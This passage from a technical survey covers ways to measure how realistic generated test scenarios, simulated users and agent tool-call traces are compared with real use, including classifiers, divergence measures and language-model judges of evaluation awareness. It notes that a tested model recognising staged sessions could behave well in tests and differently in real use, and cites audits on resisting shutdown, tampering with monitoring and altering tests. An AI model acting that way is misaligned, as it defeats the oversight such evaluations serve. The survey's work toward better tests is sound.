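where m is the average number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size. The same correction applies approximately to a classifier's accuracy, with ρ as the correlation between its errors. For groups of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 test items are worth about 294 independent ones. The accuracy needed for significance at the 5% level rises from 52.6% to 54.8%. In a permutation test, the developer should shuffle the source labels between whole groups rather than single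 items.

### Comparing real sessions with other real sessions

Two sets of real sessions can also differ. A developer needs to know what AUC the same kind of classifier gets on two real sets of similar size before drawing strong conclusions from an AUC of 0.85 between generated and real scenarios.

A classifier trained to tell apart two random parts of one real set should have an AUC of about 0.5, and a score well above that points to an error in the procedure. One of the public datasets that Pan and colleagues used was close to such a control, with an AUC of 0.49 between its training and test parts. None of the corrections they tried changed the model's performance on it.

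Comparing real sets from different teams, products or months shows how much real use varies. The variation can be large. A classifier perfectly separated the Uber snapshots, though both described real riders. In *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring*, a classifier distinguished real loans issued up to June 2019 from later ones with an AUC of 0.968. If a classifier separated two months of real agent use with an AUC of 0.85, the same score for a generator would not show that its scenarios are unusually far from real use. The two scores could still come from different features, such as a software version in one case and artificial pressure in the other, so the developer should inspect both classifiers.

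Lim and Neo measured a baseline for their main result by comparing real sessions with other real sessions. Their staged sessions, which begin with part of a real session, had a realism win rate of 0.42, and the complete real sessions scored 0.43 against the same 30 reference sessions. The difference was 0.012, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.040 in favour of the real sessions to 0.015 in favour of the staged ones. Had they assumed a baseline of 0.5 instead, the staged sessions' score would have suggested that the judge could often detect them. Cutting both kinds to the same length barely changed the result, at 0.44 and 0.45. The comparison uses only ten source sessions, and each staged session shares its opening with its source, which makes similar scores more likely.

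### When one set contains more harm

Developers often generate scenarios to test for harmful behaviour, so their sets contain far more opportunities for harm than real use does. Suppose 80% of generated scenarios are harmful in this sense and 2% of real ones are. A classifier that sees only harmfulness will label every harmful scenario "generated" and every other scenario "real". It is right about 80% of the generated scenarios and 98% of the real ones, so its balanced accuracy is

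(0.80 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.89.

Its AUC is also 0.89. This score reflects only the proportions of harmful and harmless scenarios, so it would be the same even if the generator's harmful scenarios were indistinguishable from real harmful ones and its harmless scenarios from real harmless ones.

A more suitable reference set can reduce the problem. Kissane and colleagues first compared their staged sessions with 25 of one researcher's own coding sessions. The researcher's sessions involved lower stakes, so a judge could pick the more harmful transcript as the test. They built a second set from ten coding sessions, ten real chats with misuse or harmful requests, and ten real chats with users in unusual or vulnerable situations. This weakened harm as a cue but introduced another cue, because two-thirds of the new set was not coding work. Lim and Neo used only coding sessions, 20 of them ordinary and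 ten in which the agent had misbehaved. For deliberate attacks, a suitable reference set may not exist. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks on language models, and points out that an adversarial benchmark can differ greatly from ordinary use but closely resemble real attacks, as its designers intended.

Another option is to hold the subject matter fixed, as in the re-creations of 50 real coding sessions, where both transcripts in each pair start from the same task. Kissane and colleagues also staged three ordinary programming tasks so they could assess the simulated environment without harm as a cue.

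If the developer already has the two sets, matching and stratifying are the simplest corrections. With 1,000 scenarios from each source, the generated set has 800 harmful and 200 harmless scenarios, and the real set has 20 and 980. Matching keeps the same number of each type from both sources, which leaves 20 harmful and 200 harmless scenarios per source and discards the other 780. Stratifying trains one classifier on the harmful scenarios and another on the harmless ones. It discards nothing, but the harmful comparison has only 20 real scenarios, and it is probably the more important one for a safety team. To find 200 harmful real scenarios, the developer would have to screen about 10,000 real sessions.

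### Conditional two-sample tests

A conditional two-sample test checks whether two sources have the same distribution once a chosen context is taken into account. Write c for the context, such as whether a scenario is harmful. The test asks whether

G(x | c) = R(x | c)

for each value of c, however common that value is in either source. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, developed a version for monitoring deployed models. Their introductory example is a camera whose reference images cover day and night, while the latest batch covers only the night. The operator wants an alarm if night-time images have changed, but not merely because it is dark. Applied to the harm example, their method works as follows.

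1. Record whether each scenario in the pool is harmful.
2. Estimate the probability that a scenario is generated, given its context. Here it is 800/820, or about 98%, for harmful scenarios and 200/1,180, or about 17%, for harmless ones.
3. Compute a statistic that mainly compares scenarios with similar contexts.
4. Assign new source labels at random with the probabilities from step 2, recompute the statistic, and repeat many times.
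5. Take as the p-value the share of these runs whose statistic exceeds the original.

Unlike an ordinary permutation test, this one preserves the link between harm and source when it shuffles the labels, so the difference in harm rates alone cannot produce a significant result.

In simulations, Cobb and Van Looveren found that narrowing the range of contexts even slightly made ordinary tests give far too many false alarms, while their test kept the false alarm rate at the intended level. Their test also detected real changes more often than a test on a matched subsample. Subsampling balances the contexts, but the test still compares items from different contexts, which adds noise.

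The contexts of generated and naturalistic scenarios have to overlap. If a generator writes threats to shut the agent down and no real user has made one, there is nothing to compare those scenarios with. When a context is continuous, such as message length, hardly any two scenarios have exactly the same value, so a useful test must also assume that scenarios with similar values behave alike. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* proves that without such an assumption, a test that keeps false alarms at 5% for every possible pair of continuous distributions has at most 5% power against any difference. A yes-or-no label such as "harmful" does not require this assumption.

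These tests can also need a lot of data. In one simulation, the same study's classifier test, which relies on density-ratio weights, gave false alarms in 22% of runs with a sample size of 200 and in 6% with a sample size of 2,000. In a harder version, where some contexts were extremely rare in one source, the test detected a real difference in only 9% of runs, even with a sample size of 2,000.

Anything the developer treats as context no longer counts as a difference. This is reasonable for a harm rate that the developer set deliberately. It would be a mistake for message length if the generator writes implausibly long requests, because the test would miss a real defect. Reporting the unadjusted score alongside the conditional one shows the effect of this choice.

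### Comparing training, test and real scenarios

A developer who trains an agent on generated scenarios can train three provenance classifiers, one for each pair among the training pool, the test set and the reference set. No known study has trained all three on agent scenarios, so the interpretations in this table are based on reasoning rather than findings. "Low" means an AUC close to the real-against-real baseline, and "high" means one well above it.

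| Training vs test | Training vs real | Test vs real | What it suggests | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | The test resembles real use in the features examined | That a better classifier would find no difference |
| Low | High | High | Training and test share artificial regularities, and a good result may reflect familiarity with them | That the agent will behave worse in real use |
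| High | High | Low | The test is realistic, and a good result is evidence that behaviour carries over from unlike scenarios | That training caused the good behaviour |
| High | Low | High | The test is the odd one out, and its result may reflect its own peculiarities | That the agent behaves well in real use |
| High | High | High | All three sets differ | Which generated set is closer to real use |

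The pattern in the second row is expected when one generator writes both the training pool and the test. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) uses images to show the danger of relying on such a test. A classifier separated real from synthetic images with very high confidence. The researchers then deliberately trained a model on correctly labelled synthetic images and wrongly labelled real ones. It did badly on real images, but anyone choosing between models on synthetic data alone would have missed this. For models trained without the wrong labels, error on synthetic images still roughly indicated error on real ones. A test can therefore be badly wrong when separability is high, but high separability alone doesn't show that it is.

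The table leaves out the three combinations with exactly one high score. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between any two of the sets is at most the sum of the other two. If a classifier separates test from real scenarios with 90% accuracy, the distance between them is at least 0.80. At least one of the other distances must then be 0.40 or more, and an ideal classifier would reach at least 70% accuracy on that pair. If the scores for both of the other pairs are near 50%, one of those classifiers has missed a difference, or the samples are too small.

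In the closest published comparison, Kaur compared two collections of adversarial prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. Kaur measured similarity rather than training classifiers, and none of the sets was a training pool. Prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to real queries. The distance between the two benchmarks (0.014 to 0.022) was about the same as their distance from real use (0.014 to 0.020). This resembles the last row of the table, so agreement between the two benchmarks would not make either one representative of ordinary use.

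### What practitioners have done with the result

Outside agent research, practitioners have used provenance classifiers both to detect differences between datasets and to improve prediction models. The simplest use is to find the features that distinguish the sources and fix their cause, as Husain did with the altered prompt template. If practitioners can't fix the cause, they can drop the features. For Uber's marketing models, Pan and colleagues trained a provenance classifier, removed the features it relied on most, and repeated the process until the classifier's AUC fell below a chosen threshold. They then trained the marketing model on the remaining features.

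*Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* tested two methods on loans from the lending company Lending Club. One was to validate on the training examples that most resembled the test data, and the other was to give such examples more weight in training. The AUCs below are for the prediction models, not the provenance classifiers, and the Uber figures are averages over three later snapshots.

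| Use of the provenance classifier | Uber marketing model | Lending Club default model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 0.724 |
| Drop telltale features | 0.642 | Not tested |
| Validate on test-like examples | 0.620 | 0.733 |
| Give test-like examples more weight | 0.625 | 0.720 |

The provenance classifiers had AUCs of 1 and 0.968, yet the best corrections added only about 0.02 and 0.01. Even the Lending Club gain is probably overstated, because it comes from the best of 20 settings, chosen by their results on the test loans. On six public datasets with a clear shift, Pan and colleagues found that test-like validation and weighting both did worse than no correction. They suspect that the noise from errors in the estimated probabilities outweighed the reduction in bias.

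Dropping features was more successful in their study, but it could also hurt performance, since a feature that reveals an example's source may also be one that the prediction model needs. Performance improved on all six datasets when decision trees or random forests chose the features, but when gradient-boosted trees chose them, the prediction model's AUC on one dataset fell from 0.64 to 0.52, little better than guessing.

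Kim and Lee (2023), in *Lightweight Boosting Models for User Response Prediction Using Adversarial Validation*, used a quicker method in a contest to predict app installations. They trained a separate provenance classifier on each feature, dropped every feature with an AUC of 0.75 or more, and finished ninth. They did not report a score with those features left in, so the benefit of dropping them is unknown. Testing features one at a time also misses differences that appear only in combination, like the deadlines and stray credentials in the earlier example.

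These corrections are harder to apply to agents. A developer can drop a column from a marketing model's data, but an agent reads the whole scenario, so the developer has to rewrite the scenario to remove a feature. This is easy if the feature is a stray formatting token, but much harder if every generated repository is implausibly tidy.

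## Trained classifiers on simulated and real conversations and tool-use traces

The user's side of a scenario is the easiest part to compare with real data, because there are large public logs of people talking to chatbots. To test an assistant over several turns, developers often use a second language model, called a user simulator, to play the user. Several groups have trained classifiers to tell simulated users from real ones.

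For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) paid 897 people to shop for clothes with a chatbot and collected 4,146 conversations. They built three simulators from Google's Gemini models. The first used only a prompt, the second also received similar real conversations as examples, and the third was fine-tuned on the real data. A small Gemini model trained as a classifier identified the source of held-out conversations with 99% accuracy, and a simpler classifier that used only single words and word pairs reached 92%. Without training, the small Gemini model reached only 57%, so studies that use untrained models as judges may miss differences that a trained classifier would detect.

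Meshi and colleagues found no significant differences between separate groups of real shoppers, so ordinary variation between people probably doesn't explain the result. However, they compared the groups using behavioural statistics, not the classifier.

### Simulated users that write like assistants

Most simulators are assistant models prompted to play a user, and developers have trained those models to be thorough, orderly and cooperative. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) showed that these habits are hard to remove by prompting. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it was unsure and asked for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, attempted an answer 61% of the time. Prompted models also rarely ended a conversation where the real user had, and their opening messages were more similar in wording to each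 other than real users' were.

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the source of this assistant bias inside a model. They had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on 720 real dialogues, once as the user and once as the assistant, and averaged the difference in its internal activations between the two roles. Adding this difference to the activations while the model wrote made its requests shorter and more casual, while subtracting it produced long, elaborate instructions.

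The change in style did not bring a matching change in behaviour. In simulated maths tutoring, the strongest setting raised the similarity between simulated and real students' writing from 2.10 to 2.33 on a five-point scale, but the similarity of their interaction stayed at 3.13. Simulated students expressed doubt in 39% of messages before the change and 57% after it, compared with 34% for real students. Their rate of mistakes rose from 13% to 25%, against a real rate of 10%, though their rate of misunderstandings moved closer to the real one. A classifier that relied on tone could rate these students as more realistic even though some of their behaviour had become less so.

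### Fine-tuning the generator on real text

Fine-tuning on real text removes many of these signs. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) generated tweets on eleven controversial topics with ordinary models and with copies fine-tuned on up to 2,000 real tweets. A classifier trained on GPT-4o's own output detected the ordinary model's tweets with 99.9% accuracy and the fine-tuned model's with 71.6%. The accuracy of GPTZero, a commercial detector, fell from 94.5% to chance. Human readers' accuracy, already low at 61%, fell to 54%.

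People also find fine-tuned simulators harder to spot in whole dialogues. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators saw a real and a simulated dialogue side by side and identified the simulated one more than 98% of the time when it came from a general-purpose model. Their accuracy was 61.8% for a simulator fine-tuned on real dialogues and 49.5% for one trained further.

| Generated text | Who or what tried to detect it | Prompted model | Fine-tuned model |
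|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, Dawkins and colleagues | Classifier trained on that generator | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| Tweets, Dawkins and colleagues | GPTZero | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Tweets, Dawkins and colleagues | Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |
| Dialogues, *TRACER* | Human annotators | Over 98% | 61.8% |
| Shopping conversations, Meshi and colleagues | Classifier trained on that simulator | 100% | 100% |

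The last row is the exception. Length explains only part of the gap between tweets and conversations, because the shopping conversations average fewer than four turns. If a classifier labels 71.6% of single messages correctly, a majority vote over three independent messages would be correct only about 80% of the time. The rest of the gap may come from a stronger classifier or from how users respond to the chatbot, which a single tweet can't show.

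Meshi and colleagues also tested each classifier on the simulator it had not trained on. The classifier trained on the fine-tuned simulator was almost as accurate on the prompted simulator's conversations, at 97.8%. But the classifier trained on the prompted simulator misclassified 96% of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations as human. Dawkins and colleagues found the same weakness in tweets, where a classifier trained on ordinary GPT-4o scored 50% on the fine-tuned version. A developer who fine-tunes a generator and reuses the old classifier may therefore measure a large improvement that a newly trained classifier would not show. *DIAL* (2025), which trains a simulator against a classifier, accordingly trains a new classifier on each new version's output.

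Off-the-shelf detectors can make a fine-tuned generator's text seem more human than it is. Naous and colleagues trained a simulator, UserLM-8b, on about 344,000 conversations from WildChat, a public log of people using ChatGPT. The commercial detector Pangram gave real users' opening messages an average 90% likelihood of human authorship, compared with 80% for UserLM-8b's and 3% or less for those of prompted assistants. Naous and colleagues point out that such detectors mainly detect the style of assistants, so a model that has lost that style can pass as human without writing as people do.

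The choice of user simulator also affected the assistant's scores. On maths and coding tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6% as the assistant when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues read the lower score as the more realistic estimate. However, UserLM-8b also conveyed somewhat less of the task and far more often added requirements that were not in it, which may explain some of the drop.

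### Accuracy and divergence for 24 simulators

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these comparisons. It tested 24 simulators, 22 of them general-purpose models and two specially trained. It used 5,000 conversations from WildChat for each of two tasks, coding and writing.

1. Give the simulator a short summary of what the real user wanted, and let it talk to an assistant.
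2. Have a language model describe the user's behaviour in every real and simulated conversation, without naming the topic. The description covers six facets: requests, responses to the assistant, background context, communication style, and two standard schemes for labelling what each utterance does, such as informing or confirming.
3. Turn each description into an embedding.
4. Sort all the embeddings into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.
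5. Compare the share of real conversations in each cluster with the share of simulated ones.

Step 5 uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let P(c) and Q(c) be the shares of real and simulated conversations in cluster c, and let M be the average of P and Q. Then

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P(c) · ln[ P(c) / M(c) ].

The divergence is 0 if the shares match in every cluster and ln 2 (about 0.69) if no cluster contains both kinds. Mehri and colleagues separately trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on the embeddings from step 3. The table gives both results for five of the simulators.

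| | Accuracy, coding | Divergence, coding | Accuracy, writing | Divergence, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users against other real users | – | 0.028 | – | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 0.246 | 97.2% | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7% | 0.248 | 96.8% | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 90.9% | 0.349 | 92.7% | 0.411 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 0.469 | 99.2% | 0.615 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 99.3% | 0.608 | 99.6% | 0.660 |

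The figures for real users are close to zero in practice. With 5,000 conversations on each side and 500 clusters, sampling error alone would produce a divergence of roughly 499 / (4 × 5,000), or 0.025. Every simulator's divergence is far higher.

Apart from UserLM-8b, all the simulators had coding accuracies between 94.7% and 99.3%. Their divergences ran from 0.246 to 0.608. Accuracy was still informative near its ceiling, since it ranked the simulators much as the divergence did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.80. What it could not show was how much of the simulated behaviour overlapped with real behaviour. The divergence limits how well any classifier could do if it knew only which cluster a conversation fell in. If a is the best balanced accuracy from the cluster alone, then

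ln 2 − h(a) ≤ JS ≤ (2a − 1) · ln 2, with h(a) = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a).

For GPT-5.4 on coding, this puts a between about 68% and 84%, well below the 94.7% the classifier achieved on the full embeddings, so much of the classifier's success must come from details finer than the 500 kinds of behaviour. For Qwen3.5-2B, a is between about 94% and 98%, so the kind of behaviour is nearly enough to identify it. Both simulators are easy to detect, but GPT-5.4's broad behaviour is like a real user's far more often.

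On coding, UserLM-8b was the hardest simulator to detect, yet its divergence was well above GPT-5.4's. Its advantage over general-purpose models was largest on communication style, so fine-tuning seems to have improved its style more than its behavior. Its results need some caution because its training data overlaps with the WildChat conversations in the test.

#### Why raw text gave low divergences

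When Mehri and colleagues embedded the conversations instead of their descriptions, GPT-5.4's coding divergence fell from 0.248 to 0.054, and Qwen3.5-122B's fell from 0.387 to 0.039, not far above sampling error. The simulators were no more realistic than before, but each simulated conversation started from the goal of a real one, so the two shared a subject and much of their vocabulary. The raw text probably clustered by subject, with about as many simulated conversations as real ones in each cluster.

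The simulators also ranked differently on raw text. UserLM-8b scored better than most simulators on the behavioural descriptions for coding, but worst of all on whole conversations. Despite the low numbers, a classifier may still do well on raw text, because it can learn whichever words differ, regardless of topic, as the word-counting classifier did with the shopping conversations.

#### How far to trust the descriptions

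Fifteen annotators tested the behavioural clusters by picking the odd one out of three descriptions, two of which came from the same cluster. They were correct 87% of the time. The ranking of simulators stayed largely the same with other embedding models, clustering methods and numbers of clusters.

The real users had talked to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to a Qwen model, so part of the measured gap may come from differences between the assistants. These tests could not address that weakness. Comparing real users with other real users doesn't control for it, because both groups had used ChatGPT.

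### Precision and recall of a generated set

A generator can differ from reality by producing things absent from real use or by omitting things present in it. A classifier's accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose half of real users are terse and half are chatty. One generator writes only chatty users, while another writes a quarter terse users, a quarter chatty users and half users who resemble no real person. Both have a total variation distance of 0.5 from real use, so the best possible balanced accuracy is 75% in each case, even though the first generator needs more variety and the second needs its unrealistic users filtered out.

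*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) introduced separate measures for the two failures because single scores for image generators did not distinguish them. In the simple version from *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019), precision is the probability that a generated item falls within the range of real ones, and recall is the probability that a real item falls within the range of generated ones. The chatty generator has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, while the other has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

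A classifier contains this information if the developer looks at its two error rates separately. The ideal classifier labels every chatty user "generated" for the first generator, so it catches everything the generator wrote and wrongly flags half of the real users. For the second generator it flags only the implausible users, so it misses half of the generated set and makes no mistakes about real people. Simon, Webster and Rabin (2019), in *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation*, worked out the general connection. Write G and R for the generated and real distributions, as before. For each λ > 0, let A be the set of items that are more than λ times as likely under the generator as in real use. Then

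precision(λ) = λ · R(A) + 1 − G(A), and recall(λ) = precision(λ) / λ.

Here R(A) is the share of real items the classifier wrongly flags, and 1 − G(A) is the share of generated items it misses. At λ = 1, precision and recall both equal 1 minus the total variation distance, so one accuracy figure cannot separate them. Precision approaches the simple version above as λ grows, and recall approaches its simple version as λ shrinks towards zero.

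Mehri and colleagues similarly used both directions of the KL divergence between real behaviour (P) and simulated behaviour (Q). KL(P ‖ Q) is large when the simulation misses real behaviour, and KL(Q ‖ P) is large when the simulation contains behaviour that real users lack. For GPT-5.4 on coding, they were almost equal, at 0.261 and 0.265. For UserLM-8b, they were 0.328 and 0.388, so behaviour that real users lack was the larger problem. This fits the extra demands Naous and colleagues observed.

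The clusters also show that, on coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced users who reject a solution or ask for an alternative, but not terse, businesslike users who simply give orders. It also added enthusiasm, thanks, greetings and farewells that real users seldom include. Drawing each conversation at random from either Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 lowered the coding divergence to 0.226, below that of either model alone, presumably because each covers some behaviour that the other lacks.

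Mehri and colleagues' conclusion that simulators miss some of the variety in real users' utterances is weaker than their other readings. They based it on KL(P ‖ Q) tending to exceed KL(Q ‖ P) for coding under the second labelling scheme for utterances. But their comparison of real users with other real users has the same imbalance, 0.630 against 0.414, so the measure itself may be producing it.

Low precision can also be deliberate, as when a safety team adds rare or hostile requests. Such a team should worry more about low recall.

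### Tool-calling traces

Wang and colleagues built SynAE to cover agents' tool calls, which chat logs leave out. It uses a set of separate measures instead of a single classifier. Its "real" data come from three existing benchmarks rather than logs of real use: 225 conversations about tourist attractions from T1, 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL, and 260 planning questions from ACP. The experiments therefore test whether the measures detect known damage to a dataset, but they can't show how far generated traces are from real use.

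The fidelity measures, which compare a generated set with the original, cover four aspects.

- *Instructions.* SynAE compares attributes such as length, number of turns and subject, and how closely each message relates to the one before it. It also estimates precision and recall by checking whether each item's embedding lies close enough to an item in the other set.
- *Tool choice.* It computes the total variation distance between the two sets' overall use of tools, and compares the number of calls per trace.
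- *Call order.* It compares which tool comes next after a given call or sequence of calls. If the original agent always searches before booking and the generated one books before searching, tool choice matches perfectly and call order does not.
- *Downstream results.* Three small agents attempt both sets of tasks. SynAE records the average difference in their success rates and whether the agents finish in the same order.

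Wang and colleagues then damaged the benchmarks in controlled ways. They blanked out part of each instruction and had a language model fill the gaps, filled part of the set with copies of a single conversation, or had a model write new conversations from a few examples or none. The table shows some results on T1. Precision and recall refer to the agent's final answers, and a rank correlation of 1 means the three agents kept their order.

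| Change to the T1 conversations | Precision | Recall | Tool-choice distance | Difference in success rate | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of text blanked and refilled | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.018 | 0.052 | 1.0 |
| 90% of text blanked and refilled | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.041 | 0.160 | 1.0 |
| Half the set copies one conversation | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.031 | 0.053 | 1.0 |
| The whole set copies one conversation | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.094 | 0.183 | 1.0 |
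| New conversations, no examples | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.5 |

Blanking mainly lowered precision, while copying lowered recall and left precision near 1. Blanking also increased the diversity of the instructions, while copying reduced it. Tool choice hardly changed on T1 under any of these conditions, but on BFCL the tool-choice distance rose from 0.11 to 0.91 as copies made up more of the set. Simple comparisons of vocabulary improved steadily as the model was given more examples, but not every measure did. With three fixed examples instead of one, precision on T1 rose from 0.07 to 0.31 and recall fell from 0.31 to 0.27. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single metric is enough.

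The downstream columns support them in a way that matters for safety tests. The conversations written without examples resembled the originals least, with a precision of 0.04, yet they had the smallest difference in success rate of any altered version of T1. Even so, two of the three agents swapped ranks, while a set made of one conversation repeated 225 times kept all three in order. Ranking three agents is a coarse measure, since swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. The success rates are also flawed, because Llama-3.1-8B, one of the three agents, wrote the reference tool calls for the altered conversations.

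Agents' success rates can also differ between sets of traces with similar fidelity scores. Wang and colleagues had Nvidia's Nemotron model generate two versions of T1 that differed only in temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. None of the fidelity measures on the traces differed by more than 0.1 between the versions. The three agents had succeeded 100%, 64% and 96% of the time on the original tasks. They succeeded 100%, 56% and 64% of the time on the lower-temperature version, and 100%, 32% and 30% on the higher-temperature one.

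## Language models as judges of which transcript is real

A developer can show a language model some transcripts and ask which ones came from real use, instead of training a classifier. This needs no labelled training data, but developers mainly use the method because the judge can be the model under test. A trained classifier may separate staged sessions from real ones by a detail that would never affect an agent. If the tested model can tell them apart, it could behave well in staged sessions and differently in real use. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested evaluation awareness, and most studies of language-model judges aim to measure it.

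These studies usually compare tests with real use, which differs slightly from comparing generated scenarios with naturalistic ones. People wrote many of the tests, and a judge can recognise an exam question by its four lettered answers, whether a person or a model wrote it. Staged agent sessions, in which a language model simulates the user and the computer, are closer to the generated scenarios a developer would want to check.

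### Asking whether a transcript is a test

Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They asked nine leading models whether each of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from a test or from real use (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, *EvalDetectBench*, 2026). The best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent sessions. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports an AUC of about 0.92 for people, so the models were good at the task but not as good as people overall.

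For an interim report from the same project, *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, the three authors rated 198 scenarios by how real they looked. Ratings by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correlated with theirs at about 0.6 for chats and 0.8 for agent sessions. The researchers tried 162 ways of asking the models, and a question that worked well for one model and dataset often did worse for another. Multiple-choice options made a chat look like a test, and typing errors made it look real. In agent sessions, a formal system prompt seemed to signal real use, but the researchers had produced the "real" sessions themselves with a single coding tool, and they suspected that the formal prompt mostly identified that tool.

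Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and more recent transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each judge answered up to five yes-or-no questions about each transcript, and the share of "test" answers became the transcript's score. Across 12 judges, the AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. Among the Claude models, the AUC rose from 0.76 for Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Opus 4.6. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2025, because the transcripts differ.

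The mix of chats and agent sessions probably helped the judges a little. Chats made up 76% of the tests but 56% of the real transcripts, so a rule that called every chat a test and every agent session real would have an AUC of about 0.60.

The wording of the questions can matter more than the choice of judge. On two benchmarks built from practical work tasks, GPT-5.4 classified between 0% and 5% of the transcripts as tests when asked about the motive behind the request, but above 89% of the same transcripts when asked where the request came from. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues therefore used a fifth of the data to choose the best questions for each judge. Using a fixed set of questions lowered some judges' AUC by as much as 0.08.

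A direct question may also make a model score every transcript as more test-like. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not change if they all rise by the same amount. It can change if the question raises the scores of ambiguous real sessions more than those of obvious tests.

Judges' scores also depend on which agent appears in the transcript. In one experiment, six models each judged real coding sessions run by all six. The agent's identity accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the most like real use. The effect remained after another model rewrote up to nine of the last messages. Kissane and colleagues saw no such effect, but they tested only ten sessions per agent. A developer who compares staged sessions of one model with real sessions of another may therefore also be measuring the difference between the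 two agents. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend taking the real sessions from the judge's own model family.

### The realism win rate

Kissane and colleagues always showed the judge one staged and one real transcript, so they didn't have to decide what counts as a high score. They produced the staged transcripts with Petri, an open-source tool for automated audits. An auditor model plays the user and makes up the results of tool calls, and the model under test responds.

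1. Take one staged transcript and a reference set of real ones.
2. Show the judge the staged transcript beside one of the real ones. The prompt explains that one comes from a synthetic test and the other from a real user, and asks for a ranking from least to most realistic.
3. Repeat this with every transcript in the reference set.
4. Record the share of pairs in which the judge ranked the staged transcript as more realistic.

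That share, the realism win rate, averaged 4.6% in 50 ordinary Petri audits of whether an agent would alter a test rather than fix the code, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge.

The win rate has a simple connection with the AUC. Suppose the judge gives each transcript a single score s for how much it looks like a test, and ranks every pair by that score. A generated transcript g then wins against a real transcript r when s(g) < s(r), while the AUC is the probability that s(g) > s(r). Leaving ties aside,

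realism win rate = 1 − AUC.

A win rate of 10% thus matches an AUC of 0.90, and a win rate of 50% is chance. A rate far above 50% would mean that the judge can tell the two kinds of transcript apart but mistakes the generated ones for real, so it would not indicate more realism than a rate of 50%.

An actual judge need not have one consistent score, because its view of a transcript can depend on the one beside it. The win rate W still gives a lower bound on the total variation distance, provided that the judge sees each pair in both orders. The best possible judge of pairs ranks them by a single score, the ratio of the two probability densities, and no inconsistent judge can beat it. The earlier bound for the AUC then becomes

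TV ≥ 1 − √(2W).

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* reports win rates for four newer models on standard Petri audits. Each model judged the audits it had undergone. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the formulas above, without accounting for sampling error.

| Tested model, also the judge | Realism win rate | Matching AUC | Least total variation distance |
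|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.86 |

These models can therefore easily tell standard audits from real conversations. However, the comparison used only 20 real conversations, all from WildChat, so part of the distance may reflect what those users happened to talk about.

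#### The reference set and the judge

The two reference sets that Kissane and colleagues used contain only 25 and 30 transcripts from narrow sources, and the researchers warn that the win rate depends heavily on the choice of reference set.

They also tried a harder version, in which the judge had to find one staged transcript among many real ones. They dropped it partly because the judge could pick whichever transcript differed most from the others. Its explanations would cite, for example, one transcript being much longer than the rest, although there was little reason to think it associated length with tests. This shortcut is harder to use with only two transcripts, because a single pair doesn't show which one is unusual for the collection.

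A win rate depends on the judge as much as on the reference set. When Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 judged the same audits, they differed greatly in how often they found the staged one. Win rates for two generators are therefore comparable only if the judge and the reference set stay the same. The table above breaks this rule on purpose, because it is meant to show what each tested model can recognise.

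Kissane and colleagues validated the win rate by comparing it with two other measures. For one, Sonnet 4.5 rated a single transcript from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). The other was how often the tested model voiced suspicion. All three measures agreed on which audits were more realistic on average. The win rate varied smoothly across audits, while the single ratings clustered around a few values, so the win rate is better at detecting small improvements. The agreement is weaker evidence because Sonnet 4.5 was the judge for all three measures, and any blind spot it has would affect them all.

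### Order effects and single ratings

In 2026, Menon tested whether the order of the two transcripts affects the verdict. The staged transcripts were ten Petri audits, five about resisting shutdown and five about tampering with monitoring. The real ones were ten WildChat conversations about technical work. Each judge saw every pair three times in each order.

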